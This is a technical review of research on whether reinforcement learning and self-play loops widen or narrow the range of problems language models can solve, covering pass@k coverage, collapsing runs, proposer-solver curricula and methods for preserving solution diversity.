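To support their claim that reinforcement learning does teach a model to solve new problems, Yuan and colleagues tracked the 265 problems that the original model had failed on all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of them at least once, but after 20 epochs it solved only 38.

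Many of these gains could be luck. Suppose training hasn't changed the success rate on a problem, and the two models produce one correct answer in their 512 attempts. Half the time that answer would come from the trained model and look like a new ability. If they produced five correct answers, all five would come from the trained model only about 3% of the time.

At epoch 20, the trained model solved only 3 of the 38 gained problems five or more times. With hundreds of problems tested, a few gains of that size could appear by chance. The original model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times. The experiment is strong evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems, but weak evidence that it learned to solve new ones.

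### Training only on failures

In a more direct test, Yuan and colleagues updated the model in each run only on problems with a set number of correct rollouts out of eight (zero, one, four or eight). Training only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the original model's on two benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct rollouts could lower it, and the declines were larger at higher success rates.

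Here the model learns even from groups in which every rollout is wrong, which would teach it nothing under GRPO. This is because a wrong rollout earns −1, a correct one earns +1, and the method doesn't subtract the group's average reward. Eight wrong rollouts therefore produce eight updates, each of which makes one wrong solution less likely but doesn't reinforce a correct one.

It isn't obvious why that should help. Suppose every answer has its own score, and the model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time, one wrong answer 60% and another 39.9%. A step of size 1 against the more common wrong answer cuts its probability to 40%. Nearly all of the freed probability goes to the other wrong answer, which rises to 60%, while the right answer rises only from 0.1% to 0.1003%.

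Penalties on one problem's wrong answers do almost nothing to make a very rare right answer to the same problem more likely. The benefit of these penalties probably comes from shared parameters, for example if they discourage an error that the model makes on many problems. Some of it may also come from problems that the model could already solve occasionally, since these often produce groups of answers that are all wrong.

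The runs also differ in their balance of rewards and penalties, which weakens the comparison. Training on all-wrong groups only lowers the probability of the sampled solutions, and training on all-correct groups only raises it. Coverage may have fallen because the model reinforced correct solutions, rather than because those solutions came from problems it had already solved. Testing this would require keeping the balance the same across the runs.

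GRPO doesn't train on all-correct or all-wrong groups, so using it partly tests whether practice on problems with all-correct groups causes the loss. When Yuan and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO, pass@256 still fell, from 96.2% to 93.0% on a 500-problem test from MATH and from 53.3% to 46.7% (two problems out of 30) on AIME 2025. Practice on problems with all-correct groups therefore can't be the only cause. Yuan and colleagues ran each method only once, on a single 7-billion-parameter model.

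### Runs that collapse altogether

In the runs described so far, first-attempt accuracy rose or held steady while coverage fell. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes runs in which accuracy itself collapsed. Lin trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on competitive programming with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, and a grader that ran the model's code. Accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. The problems came from the same distribution throughout, so a change of task can't explain the fall.

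This was a single run. Lin then resumed training from different points in the run, for 20 more steps each time. The model from step 50 finished at 81% and the one from step 150 at 0%, so more training did not easily reverse the damage.

A KL penalty for moving away from a reference model didn't prevent the collapse. Lin trained the model in three consecutive runs of 50 steps, and accuracy peaked at 94% or higher in every run, with or without the penalty. The runs ended at 6%, 75% and 22% without the penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed one. Lin suggests that the penalty kept each new run close to the damaged model produced by the previous one.

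Lin compared algorithms using chains of ten 20-step runs. By the end of a run, accuracy had fallen from its peak by an average of 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 points with GRPO. GRPO's advantage was that accuracy held up better from one run to the next.

These drops probably overstate the problem. The peak is the highest of up to 20 noisy measurements, so some decline would appear even if the model's ability stayed constant. The measurements after training are also inconsistent. For models trained through five runs in a row, Lin reports an average accuracy of 12.3% on Python problems in one comparison and 41.5% in a later re-evaluation. The 200-step collapse is too large to be noise, but it isn't clear how typical it is.

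Lin tracked only first-attempt accuracy during training, so the study doesn't show whether the model lost its hard problems before its easy ones. A model at 0% has either lost both kinds of problem or stopped writing code that the grader accepts. In either case, a self-improvement loop has no successes left to train on.

### Does longer training expand coverage?

Some researchers argue that earlier experiments were too short to show what reinforcement learning can do. The best-known example of longer training is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which Liu, Diao and colleagues presented in 2025 as a way to expand the range of problems a model can solve. The question-by-question comparison by Wu and colleagues tests this claim because it used models from the ProRL project. It found more losses than gains. BroRL, a successor to ProRL, relies on very large groups of rollouts.

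Long training doesn't always reduce coverage. Zhu and Han went through their training problems about 77 times, nearly four times as often as Yuan and colleagues. Pass@256 on 90 AIME problems still rose slightly, from 57.8% to 60.0%, or about two problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gained 3.9 points. Zhu and Han also used newer models, a small KL penalty and a different problem set, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

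The choice of problems can make a larger difference. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) matches the training problems to the limit of the model's current ability. Across five model settings, the original models failed 538 problems on all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved problems fell to 350, which implies that the models no longer solved 38 problems they had solved before.

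That is nearly six gains for every loss, whereas Yuan and colleagues found four losses for every gain. Luck alone would produce about equal numbers of gains and losses, so the curriculum probably raised success rates on many of the unsolved problems. As with the gains Wu and colleagues counted, the original success rates needn't have been zero, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A user with a limited number of attempts benefits equally whether the original rate was zero or just very low.

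*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning can keep extending the number of reasoning steps a model can handle, using generated problems whose difficulty the researchers could control exactly. They report that the training effort needed grows as a power of the reasoning depth, for several algorithms and models. If the power were 2, for example, doubling the depth would take four times the effort. This is more encouraging than the exponentially longer plateaus that Schaul and colleagues found when many tasks interfered with one another. But the generated problems were designed so that longer chains build on shorter ones, which may not be true of a mixed set of mathematics problems.

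Recalling facts differs from solving problems because a model usually can't work out a forgotten fact by reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on three sets of factual questions. The trained models had a substantial lead with up to 64 attempts per question, but the lead narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The researchers conclude that training mainly made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they already knew and added few new ones.

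### Training a trillion-parameter model

Most of these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) came closest to the scale of the leading systems by training a model with a trillion parameters, starting from a base model and using no human-written examples of reasoning. Early in training, pass@1024 on mathematics problems rose, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening.

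If that pattern is general, studies may disagree about coverage partly because they measured different phases of training. Yuan and colleagues also found that new problems became solvable mostly in the first few epochs. But coverage then fell in their run, while the larger model's coverage held steady.

The early rise may be largely due to the base model. Tang and colleagues note that theirs rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step and tended to give short answers. They gradually raised the length limit during training and used a loss that favoured longer correct solutions. A model that learns to write out its work can suddenly solve many problems for which it already had the mathematical knowledge. A model that already reasons at length before training has less to gain in this way.

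The training also included a step that resembles filtered self-training. After the first round of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem, kept the shortest correct one, cut passages that the model labeled redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. They did this to shorten the reasoning and stabilize later training. Keeping one solution per problem gives every solved problem the same weight, but it also removes longer methods from the data.

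A model's pass@1024 curve can stay flat even if it loses the ability to solve some problems, because gains on other problems can offset the losses, as they partly did in the run by Yuan and colleagues. Detecting these changes requires a problem-by-problem comparison like theirs, with enough attempts at each problem to rule out luck.

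## Do models that write their own problems avoid the narrowing?

Models that write their own problems still narrow when the proposer is rewarded only for difficulty. In two replications of the best-known loop of this kind, the proposer soon began repeating the same sorts of problem. Loops that direct the proposer toward a fixed list of hard problems have kept improving for longer.

A proposer could help most with problems that the solver almost never gets right. Suppose the proposer writes an easier, related problem that the solver gets right 30% of the time. A group of eight rollouts then contains at least one correct answer 94% of the time, and practice on the easier problem may raise the success rate on the original. A fixed problem set would include such a problem only by chance.

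But the proposer also chooses the topics. With a fixed problem set, the solver keeps attempting geometry problems even if it rarely solves them. If the proposer stops writing geometry problems, the solver gets no geometry practice.

### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and no outside problems. Each round has four steps:

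1. Score. The proposer writes mathematics problems, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed for now, answers each one several times.
2. Train the proposer. GRPO makes problems with a high reward more likely.
3. Filter. The updated proposer writes a large pool of problems. The loop keeps those on which 30% to 70% of the solver's answers agree.
4. Train the solver. GRPO trains it on the kept problems, with the majority answer as the answer key.

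Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, give the proposer's reward as

min(acc, 1 − acc)

where acc is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. Outside the 30–70% band the reward is zero. If five of ten answers agree, the proposer earns 0.5. If seven agree it earns 0.3, and if all ten agree it earns nothing.

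Despite its name, acc measures agreement, not accuracy. The reward is the same whether the solver splits evenly because a problem is hard or because its wording is ambiguous. When the majority answer is wrong, the solver still trains on it, as in other loops that rely on majority votes.

R-Zero subtracts a penalty for repetition from each problem's reward. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), it compares the problems in a batch by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and groups similar ones into clusters. The penalty is the size of the problem's cluster divided by the size of the batch. In a batch of 16, four near-copies lose 0.25 each, while a problem unlike any other loses about 0.06. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the difficulty reward as 1 − 2|acc − ½|, twice the version above, so the same penalty would carry half as much weight.

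After three rounds, Huang and colleagues report, the average score of an eight-billion-parameter model on general reasoning tests had risen by 3.8 points.

### Why a difficulty reward doesn't favour breadth

The difficulty reward for a problem depends only on the solver's agreement on it. So a proposer that writes only polynomial problems with 50% agreement earns as much as one that covers a hundred topics at the same agreement.

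Small differences between topics make this worse. The proposer's average reward weights each topic by how often the proposer writes about it, so it is highest when the proposer writes only about the topic with the highest average reward. Suppose geometry problems average a reward of 0.45 and algebra problems 0.40, and the proposer starts with equal numbers of both. The ideal KL-penalized update with β = 5 multiplies the ratio of geometry to algebra by e^(5 × 0.05), or about 1.28. After ten updates, each starting from the latest model, the proposer writes about 12 geometry problems for every algebra problem.

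Even with equal rewards, reinforcement learning tends to favour the more common topic, as it does with two correct answers to one problem.

Part of the loop works against this narrowing. As the solver practises geometry, its answers agree more often, so the reward for geometry falls and algebra becomes the better choice. Ideally, the proposer would move from topic to topic as the solver mastered each one. But it can also restore its reward by writing harder or more ambiguous geometry problems, and by then it may hardly write algebra. If algebra makes up 1% of its output, a batch of 16 problems includes any algebra only 15% of the time, and GRPO can't reinforce a topic that isn't in the batch.

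The repetition penalty encourages variety, but it compares problems only within a single batch and only by their wording. Sixteen versions of the same problem are penalized no more than sixteen unrelated problems if their word sequences differ enough. There is also no penalty for repeating a problem from the previous batch.

### Checking answers by running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the majority vote. One model both proposes and solves problems about short Python programs. In one type, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the solver must predict the output. In another, the solver sees the program and the output and must find an input that produces it. In the third, the solver must work out the program from examples of inputs and outputs. A code executor runs the program to provide the correct answer, so a problem can't seem difficult just because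 its wording is ambiguous.

The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or nothing if all or none succeed. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the most to a problem solved exactly once. For a problem with success rate p and n attempts, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

With eight attempts per problem, the Absolute Zero proposer's expected reward peaks at 0.65, when the solver's success rate is about 26%. At a success rate of 1% the expected reward is only 0.07, because the solver usually fails every attempt. The reward therefore favours harder problems than R-Zero's does, but it does no more to encourage variety. Absolute Zero relies for that on its prompt, which includes some of the proposer's earlier problems and an instruction to write different ones.

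Training only on these code problems also improved the models' mathematics. Average math scores rose by 10.9 points for one seven-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 for another.

*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage on a small scale by giving the released Absolute Zero model 216 programming problems. Its pass@1 was 3.9 points higher than its base model's, and its pass@20 was 1.5 points higher, a difference of about three problems. Training hadn't reduced coverage at 20 attempts, but it mostly improved reliability.

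### The proposer stalls after one round

Dineen and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to see what happens to the problems over time. Their only change to the loop was to train the solver to match the proposer's stated answer instead of the solver's own majority vote.

Most of the change in the proposer's output came between the first and second rounds, and the output barely changed after that. One measure, the Vendi score, uses sentence embeddings to estimate the number of distinct kinds of problem. For the larger model, the first round scored 40.0 and all five rounds pooled scored 42.2, so the four later rounds added almost no new kinds of problem.

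Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, stayed flat throughout, and so did a novelty rate based on embeddings. Measures of wording and of meaning can therefore both miss the stall. These results show that the proposer stopped broadening its range, but they don't by themselves show that the range shrank.

Dineen and colleagues also report that "mean difficulty" rose in the second round, from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one. Despite the measure's name, the higher values almost certainly mean that the problems got easier. Dineen and colleagues don't define the measure, but they compare its values with the 0.7 upper limit on solver agreement and later describe a collapse onto "trivially easy problems".

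The collapse seems to have happened because the proposer fell behind the solver. In each round, the proposer got at most 6 training steps while the solver got up to 20, and training tends to make a solver's answers more uniform. Dineen and colleagues argue instead that the proposer settles on a few templates that satisfy the reward, but by the fifth round only 6.4% of the larger proposer's problems fell within the 30–70% band, so the other 94% would have earned nothing.

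The proposer's stated answers also got worse. GPT-4.1 mini's independent answers matched 81% of the larger model's in the first round, 46% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Only about a third of the fifth-round problems that passed the difficulty filter had correct answers. The solver trained on those answers, so its poor progress may be due as much to wrong answers as to a lack of variety.

### Blocking words at random

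Dineen and colleagues blocked a random part of the proposer's vocabulary for each batch of problems, so that it couldn't keep using the same wording. They did this both while training the proposer and while generating problems for the solver, and exempted only the tokens needed for formatting. The table shows the solver's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds.

| Setting | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
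|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Plain loop | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% of vocabulary blocked | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% of vocabulary blocked | 36.5% | 43.8% |

Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary raised the larger model's score by 4.4 points and lowered the smaller one's by 1.8. When an eight-billion-parameter proposer wrote problems for a four-billion-parameter solver, blocking 15% of the proposer's vocabulary lowered the solver's average from 38.8% to 37.4%.

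More than four fifths of the 4.4-point gain comes from three competition tests that together have only 100 problems. The larger model had also barely improved under the plain loop, so the gain is measured against a weak baseline. Two other methods, which control the proposer's entropy, added about 2 points for the larger model but barely changed the length and content of the proposed problems. Some of the benefit may therefore have little to do with how varied the problems are.

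A separate test gives better evidence that the problems themselves had improved. Dineen and colleagues took the larger model's fifth-round problems, kept those for which GPT-5-mini's answer matched the proposer's, and trained a fresh four-billion-parameter model on them. That model averaged 41.3% over seven benchmarks when trained on problems from the vocabulary-dropout run and 38.2% when trained on problems from the plain loop.

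Blocking words also made the proposer's stated answers less accurate, by about 7 percentage points. The larger proposer still wrote about twice as many problems that passed the difficulty filter and had correct answers, 325 compared with 163.

### Rewarding neglected topics

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) found clearer evidence of shrinkage. Mishra sorted problems into 128 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each proposer's problems fell into. The base model's problems fell into 89. After R-Zero training, the proposer's problems fell into 65, and one cluster held close to 40% of them. Nearly all the problems in that cluster required finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

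Mishra's method, Prism, counts how often the proposer has visited each cluster and rewards it for going where it has rarely been. The reward is

gate(p) · (1 + 5·e^(−n_c/n̄))

where n_c is the visit count of the problem's cluster, n̄ is the average count over all clusters and p is the solver's agreement on the problem. The gate is 1 when p is 75%, falls off on either side, and is zero when p is below 50% or above 90%. The counts fade slowly and carry over from round to round, so the proposer can't collect the same bonus again in the next batch.

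At 75% agreement, a problem from an unvisited cluster earns 6, one from an average cluster earns 2.8, and one from a cluster with five times the average count earns just over 1. The bonus multiplies the gate, so a rare topic can't make up for the wrong difficulty. A problem from an unvisited cluster still earns nothing if the solver's answers agree only 40% of the time.

Mishra trained a four-billion-parameter model for four rounds. Prism's proposer used 107 of the 128 clusters. Prism's solver scored higher than R-Zero's on all seven benchmarks, by 1.0 to 4.0 points and an average of 2.6.

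The count of 107 is weak evidence of breadth, because Prism's reward uses the same clusters. A measure based on a different embedding would be more convincing, as Mishra acknowledges. The accuracy gains are also small for the size of the tests. On MATH-500, Prism's lead of 1.4 points is seven problems, and its score fell below R-Zero's when the bonus was weighted at 1 or 8 instead of 5.

Prism also needs outside data. Mishra made its clusters from about 12,500 problems in MATH, so the set of topics comes from people, and a kind of problem missing from MATH has no cluster of its own. One of the seven benchmarks also comes from MATH.

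Other systems bring in topics from outside more directly. In Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues' *Tool-R0* (2026), a model learns to call software tools. The loop draws a subject area, a number of tools and a number of calls from a distribution the user sets, and the proposer must write a task to match. The proposer therefore doesn't control the mix of subjects.

Some of the narrowness of a model that writes its own problems is present before self-training starts, because language models repeat themselves when nothing guides their choice of topic. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models for 1,000 tasks each. Without example tasks, the best Vendi score, a measure of diversity, was 12.0. When the prompts drew on a set of 175 existing tasks, the score reached 29.1.

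Neither Dineen and colleagues nor Mishra reports the solver's pass@k at large k, so it isn't clear whether more varied problems also raise coverage.

### Aiming at problems the model can't solve

A fixed list of unsolved problems can also guide the problems a proposer writes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run of this kind. It used a model with seven billion parameters, and the targets were 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof.

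For each target theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The solver then makes eight attempts at every theorem, old and new. The proposer's reward is the product of two scores. The first is one minus the solver's success rate, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. The second comes from another copy of the model, the guide, which rates how relevant the new theorem is to its target and how cleanly it is stated.

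This loop ran for 200 rounds and was still improving. In fewer than 80 rounds, it passed the level where ordinary reinforcement learning would plateau, as estimated from a fitted curve. The main measure counts every theorem the solver has ever proved, so it can't reveal forgetting. But pass@8 on the same theorems also rose steadily, so the solver was not losing old proofs as fast as it found new ones.

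Reinforcement learning alone failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in four million attempts. Self-play proved almost 10% of these in eight million attempts. The extra attempts may account for some of those proofs, but the gains began early in training.

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

- Without the guide, the loop did slightly worse at every stage. The fitted curves level off at 65.5% of targets, compared with 67.1% for the full method.
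- With a proposer that never trained, the loop did worse again, though still better than reinforcement learning alone. The solver soon mastered everything this proposer tended to write.
- Without either the targets or the guide, so that only difficulty mattered, the loop did no better than reinforcement learning alone.

The last version most closely resembles R-Zero and Absolute Zero. Its proposer kept producing theorems of suitable difficulty, but practicing on them didn't help the solver prove any more targets. The targets seem to matter more than the guide, since removing only the guide left most of the loop's advantage intact.

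The guide did prevent one kind of collapse. Without it, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions of the proposer's theorems also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such theorems are hard enough to earn a reward but teach little. However, the guide had outside help. The researchers refined its instructions by reading the proposer's output during a long test run, and taught it the required format with 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini.

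The run also shows how the two kinds of narrowing can make each other worse. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the solver's entropy collapsed, and the solver proved each theorem either almost every time or almost never. The proposer gets no reward for a theorem the solver never proves and almost none for one it always proves, so it had almost no signal to learn from. Self-play then did no better than that algorithm on its own.

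Jana and colleagues apply a similar idea to programming. They selected 146 problems that their base model, several reinforcement learning runs and the Absolute Zero model had all failed in 100 attempts. In GASP, the proposer reads one of these targets and writes an easier variant, which the loop accepts if the solver succeeds 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer then writes a harder version of the variant without seeing the target, and the loop accepts it if the solver succeeds 10% to 50% of the time. The loop also rejects problems that are too similar to earlier ones. Without that rule, some runs lost variety and the results became less consistent.

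Across three runs, GASP's solver solved 11 of the 146 targets at least once. Jana and colleagues note that Absolute Zero solved none, but they chose only targets it had failed to solve, so this is weak evidence of which method is better. The general test of 216 separate programming problems is a fairer comparison. Pass@20 there was 33.7% for GASP, 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for reinforcement learning on real problems. The two-step design seems to have helped with the targets, because a version that went straight to hard variants solved only two. The runs stopped after about 50 iterations, when the computing budget ran out, and pass@20 was still rising.

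SOAR, a method by Sundaram and colleagues (2026), trains the solver on the proposer's problems and rewards the proposer according to how much the solver then improves on a set of hard mathematics problems. This removes the need to guess which difficulty or topic will help. Jana and colleagues point out, though, that every reward requires a round of training and testing, and that the signal is sparse when the targets are very hard. Suppose training raises the success rate on each of 100 targets from zero to 0.1%. With eight attempts at each, there would still be a 45% chance of no correct answers, in which case the proposer would get no credit for useful problems.

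### How much forgetting can a curriculum tolerate?

GASP's solver often solved a target at one checkpoint and failed it at the next. Jiang (2026), in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?*, analyses how such forgetting limits a loop that writes its own problems. The theory extends earlier work by Chen and Li (2026) and represents problems as points in a network, with links between similar ones. It makes four assumptions:

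- The solver "knows" a problem if its success rate is at least p, and success rates on linked problems differ by at most p/2.
- In each round, the solver knows all but a share ε of the problems it is training on. It may forget any others.
- The proposer starts from a current problem and writes one close to it in the network.
- The loop keeps the new problem if the solver's success rate on it is at least p/2, as judged by a fixed verifier.

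The share ε is the training error. A loop tolerates a given error if the number of known problems keeps growing no matter what the solver forgets, so the analysis covers the worst case.

Jiang's main example is a tree-shaped network. Three paths lead out from the starting problem, and each runs for L steps before it splits in two. In the middle of a path, both directions look alike. A proposer without memory has only information about the nearby network and the success rates there, so it can't tell which direction leads to new problems. It drifts back and forth, and needs on the order of L² rounds to cover a distance of L. Because the solver can forget problems at the edge of what it can solve during that time, the tolerable error is at most on the order of 1/L².

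One step of memory means that the loop stores, with each problem, the one it came from, and never proposes going back. The proposer then moves outward all the time and crosses a path in L rounds. The number of problems at the edge doubles every L rounds, while the solver keeps at least a share 1 − ε of them in each round. The loop keeps growing if

2(1 − ε)^L > 1, that is, if ε < 1 − 2^(−1/L)

For paths of ten steps, the error limit is 6.7%. At an error of 5%, the edge grows by at least a fifth every ten rounds, because 2 × 0.95^10 is 1.20. At 7%, the factor is 0.97, and the solver can stop the growth by forgetting the right problems. A proposer that moves at random, staying put half the time, can fail at an error of just 0.17%, so remembering one earlier problem raises the error it can tolerate at least 38-fold.

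Training on old problems adds further protection, but only when the proposer has a direction. If half the training data comes from earlier rounds, the loop with one step of memory tolerates an error of at least 50%, however long the paths are. For the random proposer, old problems don't change the order of the limit.

The comparison with a random proposer holds for paths of any length. Jiang also proves a limit of the order of 1/L² for every memoryless proposer of this type, however it uses the success rates. But the constant in that proof is so large that the limit rules nothing out until a path has about 8 × 10^15 steps. This limit therefore can't predict when a real loop will stall.

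A tree also suits such a short memory, because stepping away from the previous problem always leads somewhere new. In a network with loops, the same rule could lead back to familiar problems. Jiang argues that the theory covers simplified versions of R-Zero and Absolute Zero, but R-Zero's proposer writes each problem from the same fixed prompt, not from an earlier problem, and its weights carry some memory from round to round.

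Jiang also considers a proposer that doesn't remember the previous problem but is told which neighbouring problems lie farther from the start. On the tree, this proposer tolerates exactly as much error as the one with memory, so knowing which direction leads away from the start is what matters there. A list of unsolved theorems may give Bailey and colleagues' proposer similar information, although the theory doesn't model fixed targets.

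## Keeping variety with the model's own output

A self-improvement loop can keep more of its variety without outside solutions. Some methods choose DPO pairs for variety or reward a proposer for covering neglected topics. Others train less on problems the model has mastered, or replay correct solutions it has stopped producing. None of these methods can preserve a solution the model has never found, and several lower first-attempt accuracy.

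### Evening out the mix of problems

In filtered self-training, the simplest remedy is to cap the number of solutions the loop keeps for each problem. Another is to give the model more attempts at the problems it fails. In one version, a model that gets c of its 8 attempts at a problem right receives 8 − c more. The table applies both remedies to the four example problems.

| Success rate | Share of data, plain loop | Cap of one solution | Extra attempts | Chance of no solution in eight attempts |
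|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 38% | 51% | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 38% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 22% | 10% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 3% | 1% | 92% |

The cap gives every solved problem equal weight, which cuts the ratio between the easiest and hardest problems from 90:1 to 13:1. The remaining gap comes entirely from rounds in which the model fails the harder problem on every attempt. The cap can't close that gap, and extra attempts only reduce the chance that the model gets no solution to the hardest problem from 92% to 85%.

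The cap also reduces the variety of solutions to each problem. Suppose a quarter of the model's correct solutions to the easiest problem use a rare method. Seven correct solutions would include that method 87% of the time, but a single solution would include it only 25%.

Guo and colleagues compared four ways of rebalancing the data for their vision-language models:

- Cap: keep at most four solutions per problem.
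- Repeat: copy solutions until every solved problem has as many as the model made attempts.
- Resample: give extra attempts according to the failure rate, an idea from *DART-Math* (2024), which gave harder problems more attempts.
- Restart: take a correct solution to a problem with few of them, cut it into four steps, and have the model continue from the intermediate points.

The table shows accuracy on their main test set after five rounds.

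| Model and attempts per problem | Plain loop | Cap | Repeat | Resample | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 | 42.8% | 44.7% | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 | 43.0% | 45.9% | 47.1% | 43.4% | 47.7% |
| InternVL2.5-4B, 8 | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.1% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| InternVL2.5-4B, 16 | 66.8% | 64.7% | 71.6% | 65.0% | 67.6% |

Repeating and restarting beat the plain loop in all four settings. The test set has about 800 problems, so gaps of one or two points mean little. For Qwen2-VL-7B with 16 attempts, repetition raised the hardest level's share of the data from 1.5% to 6.6% and cut the easiest level's from 51.1% to 24.8%. Repetition adds no new solutions, and part of the gain may come from longer training.

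Easy problems are still useful. When Guo and colleagues dropped every problem this model solved on all 16 attempts, its accuracy fell to 41.8%, lower than with the plain loop.

Restarting produces new solutions, but each keeps the opening of an old one, so a different overall approach is unlikely. Restarting also requires at least one correct solution to start from. Guo and colleagues scored only each model's most likely answer, so their results don't show whether any remedy increased coverage or the number of methods.

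### Choosing which problems to update

Two recent reinforcement learning methods treat unsolved problems in opposite ways, and both papers report better coverage. Bayesian Boundary Gating, by Yuan and colleagues, puts the most weight on problems with no correct rollout. Per-Problem Base Anchoring, by Zhou, stops rewarding the model on problems the original model failed.

Bayesian Boundary Gating uses Yuan and colleagues' estimate of how much each problem can still add to pass@k, with k now set to 16. With eight rollouts, a problem gets a weight of 6.0 if no rollout is correct, 2.1 if one is, 0.66 if two are and 0.19 if three are. The method leaves problems with four or more correct rollouts out of the update.

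The method builds on a version of REINFORCE that gives correct rollouts only 30% of their usual weight, so the fairest comparison is with that algorithm. The paper also tests two simpler changes to that algorithm.

| Method | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Underlying algorithm, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
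| Same, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Same, no updates on problems with 6 or more of 8 correct | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

The gating kept coverage at the original model's level and lowered first-attempt accuracy by less than two points. The simpler changes had much of the same effect. Yuan and colleagues list two sets of results for the underlying algorithm, which differ by up to 0.9 points on OlympiadBench, so gaps of about a point are uncertain. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 10 points above the original model's, but that is a difference of three problems out of 30. The method also generates rollouts for problems that it then leaves out of the update.

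Every 100 steps, Zhou's method has a frozen copy of the original model attempt each problem eight times. If any attempt is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. Otherwise the model gets only a KL penalty for moving away from the original model on that problem. Eight attempts often miss a rare solution, so many problems that the original model can solve also get only the penalty. The extra attempts add only about 1% to the number of rollouts.

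Over three training runs, anchoring raised average pass@1 on competition problems from GRPO's 25.1% to 29.0%, and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. The original model's pass@256 was 69.1%. Zhou also ran several alternatives once each on a set of 3,000 problems. The last column covers the boundary class, the problems the original model rarely solved.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change in boundary pass@256, in points |
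|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% | −18 |
| Bonus for entropy | 22.9% | 70.8% | −13 |
| Anchoring a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% | −24 |
| Leaving the anchored problems out | 26.7% | 70.5% | −12 |
| Per-Problem Base Anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% | +2 |

Simply leaving out the anchored problems produced almost half of the improvement in both pass@1 and pass@256. The KL penalty and entropy bonus were each tested at only one setting and might have done better with more tuning. Zhou's counts of lost problems are again inconsistent, with 91 in the boundary class but 73 overall.

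Both methods may work by limiting the damage that practice on easy problems does to rare solutions. Yuan and colleagues stop most updates on easy problems, while Zhou continues those updates but holds the model's behaviour on hard problems in place. This anchoring mainly protects existing ability, since a problem gets no reward while it is anchored. Neither study shows whether the models kept different ways of solving problems.

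### Changing the objective

The usual KL penalty does little to preserve a rare method because it averages over the current model's outputs. Suppose the original model uses a common method for 75% of its correct solutions and a rare one for 25%. If the trained model drops the rare method completely, the penalty for this shift reaches only log(1/0.75), or 0.29. A penalty that averages over the original model's outputs keeps growing as the rare method disappears, from about 1.2 when the method's share is 0.1% to 2.9 when it is one in a million.

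Sampling makes the difference larger, because training systems estimate the usual penalty from the current model's rollouts, which rarely include a method the model has almost stopped using. Zhou acknowledges that his anchor has the same weakness, so it has to be applied before a solution disappears.

Li and colleagues tested DPH-RL, which rehearses the original model's solutions with a penalty of the second type. They also tested a reward that favours unlikely correct solutions, and two forms of replay. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The last two columns use the same measures of variety as the DPO experiments, here taken over eight attempts at each problem.

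| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct equations | Semantic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.482 | 0.076 |
| GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.401 | 0.055 |
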